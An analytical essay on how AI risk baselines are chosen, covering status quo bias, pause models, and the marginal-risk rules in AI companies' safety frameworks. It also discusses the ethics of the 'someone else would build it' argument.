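People may also favour the present pace of AI simply because it is the present pace. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with unreliable but cheaper service. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose to keep the service they had. Only about 6% of each group wanted the other group's service.

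They propose a test for this bias, which is to ask people who think changing some quantity in one direction would be bad whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. Anyone who says yes has to explain why the present value is better than the values on either side of it. Few values have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the existing one did.

Applied to AI, the test requires anyone who says that both slower and faster development would be more dangerous to explain why the present pace is the safest. Competition, investment and the supply of chips largely determine that pace, and there is no obvious reason why they would produce the safest one. The test does not require this explanation from people who think that slower is safer and faster is more dangerous, or the reverse. It does not require it from Anthropic either, which says that it does not know which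 direction is safer.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of changing course can justify keeping the present one. A government could consistently believe that slower AI development would be safer but that enforcing it would cause a dangerous conflict with another country. They also say that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. The test is therefore stronger against someone who opposes slowing AI by a tenth than against someone who opposes a ban.

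Their "double reversal test" is useful when people defend the status quo by citing the disruption that change would cause. Suppose AI capabilities rise by 10 points a year on some index. A discovery would raise this to 14, so governments adopt a rule that cuts it back to 10. Years later the discovery stops speeding up progress, which would slow to 6 points a year if the rule stayed in place. Anyone who would keep the rule is content with a pace of 6, and needs some reason other than disruption to oppose a slowdown from 10 to 6 today. Anyone who would repeal it has to explain why 6 is too slow, perhaps because AI might reduce other dangers.

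### How the baseline moves

The course that people expect also changes from year to year. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported this as a proposal to slow everything down. The plan delays superintelligence by ten years if the baseline is the newer forecast, and by about twelve if it is the older one.

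A moving baseline can hide an increase in risk, just as comparing each AI model only with the one before can. If companies make investments that raise the risk every year, each year's increase becomes part of the next year's baseline, so continuing on the present course always counts as adding no risk. By 2030, returning to the pace of 2025 would look like a drastic slowdown. Analysts can guard against this by publishing dated forecasts and comparing later decisions with the first forecast as well as the latest.

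"Present course" can also mean either unchanged policy or an unchanged pace. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but said that its effect on the pace of AI development is less well understood. If the effect were large, a government that kept its policies would see the pace rise sharply, while one that wanted a steady pace would have to pass new rules, and both could say they were defending the status quo.

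### Estimates of what a pause would do

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled the effect of pausing frontier AI. His model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI, not necessarily extinction, and its probability is 75% if development proceeds at full speed.

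Part of the danger comes from using the current system and part from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both, and each month of it at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. If developers pause for 12 months at the start, safety research during the pause cuts that hazard to 0.493, while the wait adds only 0.018 because the first system is not very dangerous. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a risk of 40%.

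The table applies the same calculation to pauses that start later.

| When the 12-month pause starts | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the start | 40% |
| After 10 months | 47% |
| After 15 months | 67% |
| After 17 months | 90% |

By month 17 the system in use is so dangerous that using it for another year adds more risk than the research removes. This assumes people keep using it during the pause. If they switched it off, a late pause would look much better.

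The benefit also depends on how companies use their computing power. The table assumes that the supply stays constant during the pause. If it keeps growing and companies use all of it to serve customers, safety research advances at half its usual speed and development is faster when it resumes. On Gan's parameters, a pause at the start then lowers the risk by only about 5 points. At the other extreme, companies could spend a year using all their computing power for safety research, then return to the original pace of development and put everything they could spare into more safety research. Customers would get no service for 30 months, but Gan finds that the risk would be about 8%, even if safety research were about 30% less productive than he assumes.

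The model assumes the fall from 75% to 40%. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where 40% was the estimate for a system in which outside assessors measure each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce this fall. One group of forecasters has put the risk of an AI takeover this century at 25%. If that were the risk at full speed, the same early pause would lower it to about 10%.

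Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, but in this model an early pause would raise the risk by less than one percentage point even if a year of research achieved nothing. That figure assumes that all developers pause together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that some rules make the leading country's own AI safer but raise the risk for the world if a rival keeps racing.

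## Baseline three: rivals' development, as AI companies' rules use it

An AI company that stops development may not make the world safer if its rivals continue. Several AI companies have therefore written safety rules that take other developers' systems into account. These rules use a world that already contains those systems as the baseline, and *marginal risk* is the risk that the company's own systems add to it.

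Measured this way, a dangerous product can count as carrying almost no risk. If two companies sell equally capable models, a terrorist who cannot use one to make a biological weapon will use the other. Like each of Parfit's two gunmen, each company can truthfully say that it makes almost no difference, although the two companies together make the attack possible.

### From an emergency exception to a general rule

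*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how Anthropic's rule on rivals developed. The company's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a case in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

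The second version, in October 2024, no longer required an emergency. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The same rule appears in a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which adds that the rival's actions must pose a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

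The main text of version 2.1 was much stricter. If Anthropic could not protect a dangerous model adequately, even with temporary measures, it would replace it with a weaker one or delete the dangerous model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic would also pause the training of comparable models until its security was good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the commitment on the risk from Anthropic's own models. The company still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But version 2.1 required security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model if that model could dramatically speed up AI progress, and version 3.0 only recommends such security for the whole industry.

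Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. The old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals were careless. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic lacks the information to tell which situation it is in, which it expects to happen often. In that case, the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one keeps the weaker ones.

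### When Anthropic may rely on marginal risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps version 3.0's rule on marginal risk. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

This baseline depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". Suppose rivals' systems carry a 4% risk of catastrophe, but if Anthropic proposed a joint slowdown, the rivals would accept it and the risk would fall to 3%. Only 3 percentage points are then unavoidable for Anthropic. If it used 4% as its baseline, it would overlook a percentage point of risk that it could have helped to remove.

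The company must disclose more than usual when two conditions hold: it has determined that the risk imposed across the industry by systems like its own is high, and it is justifying its decision to go ahead partly by marginal risk. It then has to explain

- how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
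- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building more advanced ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk assessment. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the assessment.

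These rules make it harder to use a marginal argument quietly. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic can no longer use one. If the industry's systems carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, Anthropic could still go ahead with its own, as long as it made the four disclosures and obtained the two approvals.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines by its threshold for automated AI research.

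| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its own AI if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has done so |
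| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments requires a delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are level and at least one of them is careless. A single careless competitor cancels the duty in the second row. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument for safety, the chance that all four can is about 41%.

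The duty in the first row can also end before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its competitors and needs a year to make a model safe. If it waits, they catch up halfway through, and the duty to keep waiting ends unless they are all careful too.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that the commitments do not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company would use its own judgement to decide whether to pause.

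### Two measures in the Risk Reports

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers from its models. The February 2026 report defines two measures. *Marginal risk* is the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. *Absolute risk* is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

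Neither measure is the actual total risk. Suppose five developers pose independent risks of catastrophe. Firm F is careful, and its systems carry a 0.5% risk. Each of its four rivals carries a 2% risk. The table shows the results, and what would happen if F became as careless as the others.

| Measure | F is careful | F is as careless as its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk: what F adds to the other four | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
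| Absolute risk in Anthropic's sense: five developers like F | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Actual total from all five | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Absolute risk in this sense is a good check on F's own conduct. If F became careless, this measure would almost quadruple, although the actual total risk would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. But it is a poor measure of the danger the world is in, because it replaces four careless rivals with four copies of a careful firm. F could report an absolute risk of 2.5% when the actual total was 8.2%.

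Anthropic also uses "absolute" in other senses in its documents. When it describes its older policy, it uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk from its own models alone, which for the careful F would be 0.5%. A reader who sees that absolute risk is "low" therefore needs to know which definition applies.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low for all four dangers it assessed: sabotage by AI systems, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of such weapons. It said its ratings for sabotage and new weapons held for both measures. For new weapons, this was because its models were not yet capable enough to help much, and similar models from other developers would not be either. Anthropic therefore did not need to point to its rivals to justify going ahead.

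The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report also covers both measures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's implications for cybersecurity, points out that two of the four ratings had worsened, but neither was above "low". One of the two worsened after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The duties attached to marginal risk analysis begin only when industry-wide risk is high, so ratings like these would not trigger them.

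Anthropic decides for itself whether the risk is high, and outside reviewers have questioned parts of its reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The extra disclosures and approvals will be delayed if Anthropic is slow to recognise a rise in risk.

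### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI put its own rule on rivals in section 4.3 of the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The rule applies if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities, at the levels OpenAI calls High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards for that type of danger, but only if it

1. has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
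2. judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
3. publicly acknowledges the change
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter in one way than Anthropic's old footnote, which also covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold. A company that has to confirm what a rival has done cannot act on a forecast alone, and such forecasts are easy to make and hard to check.

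The fourth condition gives little protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51% and still be more protective than the rival.

Whether the cut would raise the overall risk depends on how easily attackers can switch. If they would all use the rival's model anyway, half of their attempts succeed whatever OpenAI does. But if half of them use OpenAI's model, perhaps because it is more capable or they already know it, the cut raises the share of all attempts that succeed from 27.5% to 49.5%. The second condition would then forbid the cut, as long as OpenAI estimated the numbers correctly.

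If every developer followed this rule, none could undercut the others, because each would have to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to. But a developer with no such rule could, by releasing one poorly protected system, give all the others grounds to relax their standards. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, criticised OpenAI's change as part of a race to the bottom.

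### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European code

Other companies take rivals into account less directly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. It did not list conditions like OpenAI's for relaxing a safeguard.

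Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework includes a comparison in its definition of danger. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios on the company's list, such as the spread of a biological weapon. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's would not uniquely enable it and so might never count as critical. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the company would first admit that the same model is dangerous and then explain why it needs less protection.

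The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies that sign it do less testing if their model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that they know well enough to compare. They must still decide whether the systemic risks from their own model are acceptable, using criteria they have set in advance, and they cannot accept those risks merely because a competitor's model is more dangerous.

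### The case for Anthropic's change

Anthropic defends its new policy as an answer to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. How much that loss matters depends on how useful such research is.

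Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has given further reasons, which Williams and Freund summarise. Anthropic's existing protections had taken great effort to develop, and he thinks security against the most capable governments is not currently possible. He also does not expect sufficient regulation. If he is right, the old policy committed Anthropic to a standard it could meet only by stopping development.

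The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger by concluding that a model fell just short of a threshold, because declaring that the model had crossed it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, the company has less to lose by admitting that the risk is high, because it can still go ahead.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more positive after studying the details. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer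 the last option because they consider it more honest.

That is a fair defence of openness, but the temptation they describe remains. The new policy removes much of the reason to understate the total risk, but a company that relies on marginal risk still has to estimate its own share of the risk, and still gains from a low estimate.

The timing of this change is also open to question. Anthropic gave up the firmer promise because it feared that careless developers would overtake a careful one that paused, and thought this likely enough to prepare for. In both February and July 2026, it wrote that this had not yet happened.

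### What the critics fear

Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. If the company had broken a promise to pause, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps led governments to step in, while keeping the promise would have shown that it took the danger seriously. They do not expect the same effect from a published report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. They are less worried than some other critics because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

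They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. After Anthropic released its first policy, eleven companies adopted similar frameworks, and many used that policy as a model. If several of them lowered their standards because Anthropic had, its assumption that rivals would be careless would become partly self-fulfilling.

They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, which would solve it. The company could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Neither would put it far behind its rivals. This is a strong objection, because the argument from competition justifies dropping only those commitments that would put a company at a disadvantage if it kept them alone.

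Their remaining worry is that Anthropic largely evaluates itself. It sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides which parts of its reports to withhold. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic has since given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such a review, but according to thezvi, the trust did not request one for the August report.

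### Baseline drift

A baseline that includes rivals' latest systems keeps moving, as does one based on the present course of AI development. Total risk can then rise a lot through steps that each look small, a problem known as *baseline drift*.

Suppose firms F and G take turns releasing models, starting when the total risk from AI is 1%. Both follow the rule that a new model may raise the total by at most a tenth of its current level, and each release raises it by the maximum. After *n* releases, the total risk is 1% × 1.1^*n*.

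| Release | Total risk before | Total risk after | Increase from this release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 10th | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 20th | 6.1% | 6.7% | 0.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 30th | 15.9% | 17.4% | 1.6 points | 16.4 points |

Every release complies with the rule, yet the total ends up more than 17 times as high as it began. F's fifteen releases have added about 7.8 points and G's about 8.6, although neither firm has had to justify more than 1.6 points at once. Because the rule is relative, each new model may add more risk as the total rises.

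The rule also leaves out how the firms affect each other. If G releases a model only because F has just released one, F's decision leads to both increases in risk. A comparison with the systems already on the market counts only the increase from F's own model.

A fixed baseline, like the 2023 one in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, would reveal the drift. OpenAI's framework also concentrates on harms that people could not have caused with the tools of a fixed year, for example 2021. But companies use these dates to help decide when a system is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, whereas the rules on rivals allow a company to proceed without those safeguards. A company can therefore measure the full rise in danger since 2023 and still go ahead because its latest step adds little danger.

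Comparisons with rivals can also push standards up. Under the last commitment in the earlier table, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's safeguard if it is better and costs no more. If the competitor made the same promise, cheap improvements by either firm would spread to the other, but neither would have to match an expensive one.

A ceiling on total risk would stop the drift. A ceiling of 5% would block the seventeenth release, which is F's, after allowing the first sixteen. But if only F observed the ceiling, G could keep releasing models and raising the total. Someone else would need to enforce the same limit on both firms. Anthropic similarly says that the best way to put its own recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

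## Whether "someone else would build it" justifies building it

Rules on marginal risk depend on an argument that people have used to defend many other kinds of work. A firm that says its rivals would build dangerous AI anyway is reasoning roughly like this:

1. If we do not build advanced AI, our rivals will.
2. The total risk would therefore be no lower if we abstained.
3. An act that leaves the total risk no higher does no harm.
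4. So we do no harm by building it.

The claim that someone else would build it anyway is called the *replaceability argument*. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the industry's motives include money and the thought "If we don't do it, somebody else will." According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said the people running these companies are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally do not believe that is possible, which he thinks is a mistake.

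### Glover's chemical-weapons scientist

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover points out that the same excuse would apply to a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber. Few people would take the excuse seriously in those cases, yet he finds it very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

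One possible answer is that small harms still count. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice one missing bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager, rather than none. This defeats the excuse that one firm adds too little risk to matter, but not the replaceability argument, because a bandit who stays at home saves each villager a bean only if no other bandit takes his place.

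Another answer is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this question gives a different result only if it leaves out relevant facts. The full question is what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever someone equally qualified would otherwise have taken it, and the answer is that it would make no difference. Glover adds that leaving out the facts can be disastrous. A state might give up its weapons because the world would be safer if every state did, and then be destroyed because no other state had.

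Glover thinks looking for side-effects is more promising. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research can look for more useful work, which the other applicants might not have done. Refusing on principle may also make such research slightly less respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Some side-effects form what Glover calls a *spiral*, in which people respond to how many others are acting in a certain way. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Similarly, an AI firm that speeds up may give its rivals a reason to hurry, and one that holds back may make it easier for them to hold back too.

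These effects do not always settle the matter. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. The scientist could still refuse on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that lies might come into the world but not through him. The principle is close to the added-risk test. Glover objects that keeping one's own conscience clear in this way may harm other people. If firm F in the earlier example left the industry and this raised the risk of extinction from 8% to 8.5%, expected deaths would rise by 40 million.

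### Three firms that each lower the risk

Suppose again that F has two rivals exactly like itself, and that the risk would be 5% if only one firm remained.

| Firms still building | Total risk | Effect if one more firm leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | rises by 0.5 points |
| 2 | 8.5% | falls by 3.5 points |
| 1 | 5% | falls by 3 points |
| 0 | 2% | |

While all three firms are building, each can truthfully say that its exit would raise the risk. But only the first exit raises it. This collective action problem leaves the firms with four times the risk they could have reached together.

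In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit compared people in such cases to a group standing on a "lower peak" in a landscape where higher ground represents better outcomes. Anyone who moves alone goes downhill, but the group could reach a higher peak by moving together.

Parfit changed his mind about what this means for each person. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in *Reasons and Persons*, he appealed to what people do together, as in his case of the two gunmen. But he also warned against judging an act by the person's share of the total result. Suppose four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners. A fifth person who joins them can claim 20 of the lives saved, but she would do more good by going elsewhere to save ten people who will otherwise die. In the same way, the 2 points of risk that come from F's own systems do not measure how much safer the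 world would be without F.

Builders can accept this, since it supports looking at what F's exit would change. They may find it harder to accept Parfit's next claim, that people who choose the best act available to them individually may still not have done what they ought to do. In his view, they should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better. If they could have persuaded the group to do so, they ought to have persuaded it.

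In the 1988 draft Parfit withdrew the appeal to what people do together. He now thought that each person could act rightly, given what the others do, even though the group acted wrongly. In practice, each person should choose the act with the best expected results, using the evidence about how others will behave. That is friendlier to F, but it still requires F to estimate how its rivals would respond. Suppose there is a probability *q* that both rivals would follow F out of the industry, and that otherwise F would leave alone. If F leaves, the expected risk is

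2% × *q* + 8.5% × (1 − *q*),

which is below 8% whenever *q* is more than 1 in 13, or about 7.7%. The threshold depends heavily on how much harm F would do by leaving alone. If the risk would then rise to 11%, *q* would have to be more than a third.

F can try to persuade its rivals without leaving first, by offering to stop if they do. If they refuse, it can carry on as before. A 1% chance that the offer leads all three to stop would lower the expected risk by 0.06 percentage points, or 4.8 million fewer expected deaths. Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore such small chances when the stakes are high. For example, a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

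Asking "what if every developer reasoned this way?" shows that the first premise may be true only because developers accept the argument. Each of the three firms builds because the others would. If all three rejected this reasoning, there might be nobody to replace a firm that left. For the reason Lyons gave, the question does not show that F should leave while its rivals stay. It is the right question, though, for a government that can regulate all three firms at once.

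### Why the danger may not slow the race

It might seem that a large enough shared danger would make everyone hold back. The economist Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, once a race has begun. A simplified version of his model has two developers. Whichever launches first has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a prize *V* and the loser gets a smaller amount *S*. A developer can then expect

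- (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* if it launches first
- (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD* if its rival launches first.

A developer gains (1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*) by launching first instead of letting its rival launch, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *V* is the winner's prize and *S* is the loser's payoff. The damage from a catastrophe, *D*, does not affect this difference because the developer suffers it whoever launches. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000. Launching first is worth −450 and letting the rival launch is worth −500, so both developers race even though both would be better off if nobody launched. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because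 the winner would still take nearly everything.

This result depends on the first premise of the replaceability argument, that the rival will launch anyway. If there were more than a 10% chance that the rival would also hold off for good, waiting would be the better choice in the example. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still decide whether to start racing. In their model, restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first.

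The simplified model also assumes that both developers are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. If each instead believes that it is the more careful one, the size of the catastrophe matters again. A larger catastrophe then gives both more reason to hurry, because each thinks it is protecting the world from the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the assumption that a rival is certain to race. They are writing mainly about countries trying to be first to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. Supporters of racing tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which the paper illustrates with these payoffs:

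| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 each | 0 for us, 4 for the rival |
| We race | 4 for us, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

Racing gives us the higher payoff whatever the rival does, yet both sides do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing might be justified if the rival were certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and argue that our racing makes the rival more likely to race. They recommend trying to influence the rival through cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence.

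If developers cared only about extinction, the three-firm example would not be a prisoner's dilemma. Once its two rivals had left, F would lower the risk from 5% to 2% by leaving too, so it would have no reason to break an agreement to stop. The temptation to break it comes from the profit and power available to the last firm in the industry. Firms that want only safety therefore need a way to stop together, but if they also want the prize, someone has to enforce the agreement. Tan suggests weakening the temptation by making developers liable for the damage from unsafe launches or by requiring the winner to share the prize.

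### Whether rivals respond to one another

F's estimate of 8.5% depends on what its rivals would do after it left. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own work may speed up other developers through copying, leaks and investment. If F's work has the same effect, its exit would slow its rivals. In the example, F's exit removes 2 points of risk and adds 2.5 points to its rivals' share. If their slower progress took 1 point off that share, the total risk would be 7.5%, and F would make the world safer by leaving.

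Nobody has measured this effect, but events in 2026 give some evidence about whether developers respond to one another. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry needed to pace its development of the most advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours. Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

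Amodei also said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices and company laptops, without waiting for others to do so. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This looks like the start of one of Glover's upward spirals, although it concerns oversight rather than speed.

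The agreement may have had other causes. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, and congressional elections were less than two months away. Legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The four leaders might have wanted to appear cautious even if Amodei had published nothing.

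The companies' handling of their models is weaker evidence of restraint. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The delay was temporary, since by November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a version of Astra among the leading models. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best existing model. Keeping a model private makes its outputs harder to copy. But Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. It used the model heavily for its own coding and data generation, and it was not slowing development broadly. Neither case shows one developer slowing down because another had.

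China has shown less sign of responding, and Berkowitz found no comparable calls to stop there. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

Even if Chinese developers ignored American restraint, their pace would still depend partly on their supply of computer chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that if nobody could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, the race could not continue at anything like its current pace. Government decisions therefore partly determine whether "someone else would build it" is true.

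### What the best reply commits builders to

Builders can accept all of this and reply that no single firm can choose a joint exit. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* argued that if one laboratory doesn't build the technology, the others probably will, unless it helps to bring about coordination among all of them. On the figures in the example, if F is more careful than its rivals, it does more good by staying until they can all stop together.

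The reply assumes that care can make a large difference. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book. They do not think any team using methods like today's could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, a careful team in the lead would be no safer than a careless one.

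A firm can also easily overestimate how careful it is. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders notes that people had a similar, plausible argument for joining the Manhattan Project, which was that they would invite a lesser horror into the world to prevent a greater one. He recommends principles to help people tell whether racing to be first is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion". F could apply this by letting outsiders compare its safety record with its rivals' and saying in advance what result would make it leave.

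F must also be willing to stop if its rivals do. Another of Parfit's cases helps explain why. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man instantly and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it and that X alone is to blame for the man's death, because he would have lived if X had acted differently.

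Builders who say they are making the best of a race that others started are claiming to be like Y. The comparison works only if the danger would end when their rivals stopped. If F would then stop too, its rivals could remove the danger by themselves, but if F would carry on for the profits, the danger would remain, so F belongs to the group that imposes it. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* disagrees with Parfit's appeal to group effects and suggests that people's intentions are what matter in such cases. On that view too, it would matter whether F was building to prevent a worse outcome or to win.

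A firm's willingness to stop if its rivals did does not always justify continuing to build. If there were only two firms and each would really stop when the other did, either could end the race by stopping first. Each might keep going because it could not be sure the other would follow. Binding rules with inspections would solve that problem, so a firm that defends its work by saying someone else would do it should support such rules. It can object to a law that would restrain only the careful firms, but it cannot consistently say that it builds only because nobody can stop its rivals and then oppose a workable law that would stop them all.

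Amodei has accepted much of this in public. His September essay called for common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from democratic governments. ABC News reports that it also proposed several levels of agreement with authoritarian governments. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, a harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

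American developers could slow down together without meeting that demanding condition. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead were nine months, they could spend up to nine more months on safety work before a Chinese project overtook them. A firm that says it is racing only to stay ahead of China therefore has no reason to refuse a joint slowdown that uses up only part of the lead.

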